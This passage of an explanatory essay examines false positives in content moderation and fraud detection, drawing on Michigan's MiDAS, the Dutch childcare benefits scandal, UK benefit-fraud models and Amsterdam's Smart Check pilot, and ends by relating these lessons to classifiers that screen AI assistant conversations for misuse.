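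These stories, like the chess channel's, show that such errors happen but not how often. A platform with 20 million harmless groups would wrongly suspend 200 of them at an error rate of 1 in 100,000 and 20,000 at a rate of 1 in 1,000. News coverage would probably look much the same in both cases, because 200 suspensions are already enough for a week of stories. Large groups also have more members who might call a journalist, whereas a group for 40 collectors of antique syringes could disappear without anyone outside it noticing.

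### Who loses content, and whether they stop posting

Surveys can reach people whose cases never made the news. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) analyzed two surveys, with 909 and 207 participants. Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported losing posts or accounts more often than others did.

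Conservative participants often described removed posts that contained misinformation, hate speech or other content that broke the platforms' rules. Transgender participants described posts removed as "adult" although they followed the rules, and Black participants often described removed posts about racism. Groups with similar removal rates can therefore have very different false-positive rates. The digital rights group EFF lists others who have long complained of wrongful removals by Meta, including artists and supporters of Palestine.

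The researchers relied on what participants remembered and chose to describe, and mostly couldn't see the posts to check whether they had followed the rules, so some participants may have been mistaken. The surveys also can't distinguish people whom platforms treat more strictly from people who post more, or who post more about disputed subjects. None of the groups was defined by a hobby, so the results support the general idea that errors are concentrated among some users, but don't show that lock-pickers are among them.

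A wrongful removal may also discourage users from posting again. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users within hours of a removal. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand why it had happened. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to say they would post again. The survey recorded only their intention to post, and people who answer a survey about a removal may be angrier than those who ignore it.

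*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) used 412 million Facebook comments to compare people whose comments had scored just above the threshold for removal with people whose comments had scored just below it. Since the comments were nearly alike, later differences between the two groups probably came from the removal. People whose comments Facebook deleted commented less and broke the rules less afterward, and the drop in rule-breaking lasted longer. For the average person near the threshold, deletion seems to have discouraged bad comments more than commenting in general.

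That is good evidence against the idea that moderation generally silences people. It is weaker evidence about people whose comments were harmless. A rude commenter can adapt by being less rude, but a gardener who adapts to being flagged for the word "hoe" will stop mentioning hoes. The study didn't look at wrongly flagged people separately, and it couldn't count people who kept quiet after seeing someone else moderated.

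### What appeals repair

Wrongly removing a post is the easiest mistake to correct, but the correction often comes too late. In December 2025 a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes asked Appeals Centre Europe to review a photo that Facebook had removed even though it was blurred as Meta's rules require. The Centre disagreed with Meta, and the photo was back up in March. A three-month wait may be tolerable for a portfolio, but even the Centre's average of 65 days would be too long for a post about a club meeting on Saturday.

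People who lose an account can lose contact with friends, years of photos and sometimes their income, and they have a much harder time appealing. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspended accounts, but it got the content it needed to make a decision in fewer than 150 cases. It overturned about a third of those suspensions. Almost all its other decisions were defaults in the user's favor. The Centre's decisions aren't binding, so a user can win and still not get the account back. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they couldn't find the post that led to the suspension, so they may have been unable to check whether the suspension was right.

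When a company reports someone to the police, several organizations make decisions about that person, and a correction by one doesn't bind the others. The German police can discard an irrelevant report without ever contacting the person, but the company that sent it may still have closed the person's email account. In Mark's case, the police fully corrected their part of the mistake, but Google didn't restore his account. Restoring it would not have changed the fact that the police had read his messages.

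## Evidence from fraud and financial-crime detection

Fraud is easier to study than most misuse because it is often possible to find out later whether it occurred. A cardholder who finds an unfamiliar charge disputes it, and the bank learns about a fraud it missed. A benefit agency can ask for bank statements and work out whether a claimant was entitled to the money.

An agency can also check cases that nobody flagged, which lets it estimate both the base rate and the number of misses. In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Housing Benefit Review local authority good practice guide* describes how officials visited every local council each year to check a sample of housing benefit awards. They classified each error as the council's mistake, the claimant's mistake or fraud. From the results, the department estimated that it had overpaid £1.26 billion in the year to September 2015.

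The evidence still has gaps. Customers don't dispute declined payments, so the bank has to ask them whether the payments were genuine. Investigators can also mistake an honest error for fraud.

### Card payments

A public dataset of 284,807 payments by European cardholders contains 492 frauds, or 0.17%. This is how a system that approves everything would compare with two invented detectors on those payments:

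| | Approves everything | 90% recall, 1% false-positive rate | 90% recall, 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frauds caught | 0 | 443 | 443 |
| Legitimate payments flagged | 0 | 2,843 | 284 |
| Accuracy | 99.83% | 98.98% | 99.88% |
| Precision | – | 13.5% | 60.9% |

The detector in the middle column catches nine frauds in ten but, like the misuse classifier in the first example, is less accurate than flagging nothing. It also raises about six false alarms for every fraud it catches. That may be fine if the bank texts the customer to confirm the payment, but much less so if it freezes the card of someone stranded abroad.

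### Michigan's automated accusations

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide many fraud cases without any human involvement. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people hadn't appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

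| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports a higher figure of 93%, from a partial review that rejected 20,965 of 22,427 findings. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives an error rate of 92%, because only 8% of appeals upheld the accusation. People who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so the 70% figure is a better guide to the findings as a whole. None of these figures is a false-positive rate, which would require knowing how many honest claimants MiDAS had checked.

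The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat. If so, MiDAS was much better at finding overpayments than at judging intent, since at least 65% of its findings involved a real overpayment but only 30% held up as fraud.

Other reversals came from misread data. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that some people hadn't earned those wages in the weeks when they claimed benefits. Someone who worked in January, lost the job in February and claimed benefits in March could appear to have committed fraud. Government Technology also reports a possible fault in the transfer of data from a 30-year-old mainframe, which officials would neither confirm nor deny.

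The penalties made these errors far more harmful. Michigan charged people up to four times the disputed amount, the highest penalty in the country, and took money from their wages and tax refunds. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency hadn't properly notified the people it accused, so they couldn't appeal in time. The state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to the Associated Press (2017).

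The agency could have prevented much of the harm with the same software if it had checked findings carefully and sent a proper letter before any penalty. Human involvement alone wasn't enough, since the agency reversed 44% of the findings that an investigator had handled. It reversed 85% of those without an investigator, which suggests that investigators helped, although they may also have received stronger cases.

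### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a discriminatory model scored childcare benefit applications for their risk of inaccuracy, and staff checked selected applications by hand (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model gave higher risk scores to applicants who had only a foreign nationality. Rules in force at the same time turned small mistakes into large debts.

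The authority also objected to the tax office's records of dual nationality, which the office should have deleted in 2014. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that more than 1.4 million people were still in those records in May 2018. The authority fined the tax office €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

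Nextens, a Dutch tax publication, reports that the country's human rights institute found parents of foreign origin were eight times as likely to be suspected of fraud. That ratio covers the tax office's whole approach, so the model alone may not explain it, since staff could also discriminate. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) covers a separate case about a list of suspected fraudsters, where an internal investigation found that managers had told staff to judge risk by nationality and appearance. Removing nationality from the childcare model would not have prevented instructions like those.

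The rules also caused harm of their own. DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that thousands of parents had to repay all the benefits they had ever received, sometimes because of the smallest mistakes. Suppose a family received €40,000 over several years and failed to report €200 of it correctly. A perfect detector of inaccuracies would correctly flag that family, but demanding the full €40,000 back would still be grossly unfair.

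Parents also had trouble finding out why the tax office had chosen to check them. The Dutch human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) notes that even people who saw their files often couldn't learn what had prompted the checks. Courts mainly examined the written reasons for a decision and didn't ask whether the tax office had discriminated when it chose whom to check. The government told parliament that it couldn't guarantee a complete set of documents about the model.

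### When a flag only starts a review

The UK's housing benefit model scores every claim for the chance that the person's entitlement has changed, and the government marks the 400,000 highest-scoring claims for councils to review. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), from the British privacy group Big Brother Watch, reports that two-thirds of the high-risk claims reviewed in a pilot were for the wrong amount, but only one-third were over three years of real use. The group estimates that unnecessary checks cost about £4.4 million.

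Precision can fall like this without the model getting worse. A pilot that reviews only the most suspicious claims should have higher precision than a national program that also reviews much less suspicious ones. The base rate could also have changed. Either way, the pilot was a poor guide to how many people with correct payments would face a review.

The one-in-three figure may be too high. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative*, councils can count a review as successful if they end a claim because the claimant didn't provide the requested information. Someone who was too ill to open the letter could therefore count as a correct flag. "The wrong amount" may also include people who were getting too little and so benefited from the review.

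The same guidance shows how one unusual group can be flagged repeatedly. People in supported accommodation are two to three times as likely as others to have their housing benefit end, and their awards are large, so they get high scores. The model does not account for a council's recent checks, and a claim stays in the monthly file after a review, so a resident could be flagged again and again with nothing to correct. The department responded by letting councils skip supported accommodation claims they had recently reviewed.

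### Measuring errors by group

The department also runs a model that looks for fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model flagged different groups and how often an official then refused the payment. A ratio of 1 means no difference from the comparison group:

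| Group | Compared with | Chance of a flag | Chance that a flag was right |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The oldest claimants, who made up 0.1% of requests, are a real example of a tiny group with an extreme error rate. They could qualify only through a younger partner or a transfer from an older benefit. The model flagged them 49 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those flags were much less likely to be correct. The share of each group's requests that was wrongly flagged must therefore have been more than 49 times as high for the oldest claimants. The department rightly warns that the sample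 is small, but it found the difference statistically significant.

Flags were about as likely to be right for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, but the model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often. This is the conflict between equal precision and equal false-positive rates described earlier. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, received assurances that the model doesn't use nationality or anything similar (IMA, 2026). The department points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so their requests can resemble those of a legitimate group. Honest members of that group then attract suspicion.

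The department's fairness test is lenient. A group passes if its two ratios are both above 1 or both below 1, so couples pass because both of theirs are below 1. But the model flagged couples nearly as often as single people and found only about a fifth as much fraud per request among them. Many honest couples probably had to wait for a check.

When an official approved a flagged request, the median delay was one day. Refusing an advance doesn't automatically end a person's benefit claim, and they can ask for another advance. The alternative could also be worse, since the department previously made every claimant attend an interview before paying an advance, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of how the system works.

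An official decides every flagged case without seeing the score or knowing that the model flagged it. The department also mixes in requests that the model rated low-risk. This makes it harder for officials to assume that every case is suspicious, and helps the department estimate what the model misses. The design is much better than Michigan's, although a flag is still judged right or wrong only by whether an official refused the payment.

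Requests flagged by the model are fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in a random sample. If 5% of all requests were fraudulent, about 14.5% of flags would be correct. The department doesn't publish the fraud rate or the share of flags that are correct. It says the sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that officials check the same fraction of each group, because a sample made up of half of each could not produce a ratio above 2.

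### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam went further than any of these agencies in trying to measure who was affected by errors and correct any imbalance. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to replace caseworkers in deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias.

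Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a model trained on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, past benefits and number of addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, along with postal codes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual facts.

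An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The model learned to predict the label "investigation-worthy", which included paperwork errors as well as fraud. The city admitted that this label was partly subjective.

Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data. For the original model, four ways of measuring errors gave conflicting results:

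| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

A larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, but non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were far more likely to be flagged. The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

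That choice has a weakness because the two groups differed in how many applicants warranted investigation. The percentages imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the others did, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch group could be flagged wrongly. Even if the city had got the model to wrongly flag 13.7% of each group, it would have flagged about 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

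In a trial without consequences for applicants, the original model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same comparison on its caseworkers, which organizations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, people with Western nationalities counted for more and people with non-Western nationalities for less. Among the other cases, the team did the reverse. This almost eliminated the gap by nationality, and the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap between parents and people without children grew, and the city hadn't checked for that.

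The pilot in 2023 used real applications, nearly 1,600 of them, and the flags now led to real investigations. The results were disappointing:

- The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, when the aim was to flag fewer.
- It was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed an investigation.
- It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the original pattern.

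Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags partly to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of wrong flags, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the bias had reversed.

Chance might explain some of the difference. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 88 of the women and 72 of the men. That is also a difference of 22%, and one at least that large would occur nearly one time in five even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men. If there were more wrong flags, the same percentage difference would be less likely to occur by chance. The city's data has other limits, since officials couldn't fully reproduce their earlier results when they reran parts of the analysis.

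Paul de Koning, the pilot's manager, wanted about another year of testing, but accepted that the city couldn't say for certain that the model didn't discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consulting firm.

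An advisory council that included welfare recipients had opposed the project from early on. It argued that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting the bias against migrants as a group could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighborhoods, worse off in a way that would be hard to notice.

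Ending the pilot didn't remove the bias, because the city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this decision also had biased results. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases, but has postponed it several times.

### Money-laundering alerts and closed accounts

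People in banking often say that more than 90% of money-laundering alerts are false. The figure comes from industry sources, and companies that sell detection software have a reason to repeat it. It may well be true, since laundering is rare among ordinary payments, but its meaning depends on what counts as a correct alert.

Suppose a bank's software raises 10,000 alerts. Analysts dismiss 9,500 and report 500 to the authorities, who eventually prove laundering in 50 cases. The share of false alerts is 95% if every reported alert counts as correct, and 99.5% if only the proven ones do. Neither figure is exact, because some of the dismissed alerts may have been real laundering that an analyst didn't recognize, and some of the 450 unproven reports may have been correct. Missed laundering is harder to discover than missed card fraud, which victims report, because a successful launderer has no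 reason to tell the bank.

A bank can also avoid alerts by closing the accounts that trigger them, even if it doesn't suspect the customers of wrongdoing. A small charity that pays staff in a war zone might earn the bank £50 a year. If its payments trigger two alerts a year and each costs £40 to investigate, the bank loses money on the account even if every investigation clears the charity. The same calculation applies to a migrant who regularly sends cash home or a dealer in antique weapons.

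Closures like these don't lower the precision of the alerts and may even raise it, because they remove the customers who attracted the most false alarms. Anti-money-laundering laws can also prevent banks from telling customers about a report, which makes it hard for an honest customer to clear up a misunderstanding.

### How far the comparison with AI misuse goes

Fraud is common enough for auditors to measure its base rate by checking payments. An auditor needs roughly 100 confirmed cases to estimate a base rate to within about 20%, which means checking around 58,000 payments at the rate in the European card data. If 1 conversation in a million with an AI assistant were an attempt to build a weapon, the auditor would have to read about 100 million conversations to find as many cases. The auditor would also have no equivalent of the reports that cardholders make when a classifier misses a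 fraudulent payment.

Random audits are more realistic for common kinds of AI misuse, such as scams and harassment, than for rare ones. Companies could also copy the UK practice of mixing unflagged cases into the review queue and hiding the score from reviewers. Neither method requires outcomes to be as clear as they are in banking.

Losses from fraud are also limited, which affects how many false alarms are acceptable. The UK department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. If a wrong flag costs £20 in staff time and inconvenience, the earlier cost rule justifies a check when the chance of fraud is above about 3.4%. Flags that were right only 1.9% of the time, as in the AI example, would cost the department more than they saved. A weapons classifier can reasonably be less precise because a miss could do far more harm, but treating its flags as proof, as Michigan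 did with its own, would still be wrong.

Amsterdam's experience suggests that correcting a classifier's bias once may not be enough. The city could at least check the results against records of its applicants' sex and nationality, but an AI company has no such record of its users' hobbies.
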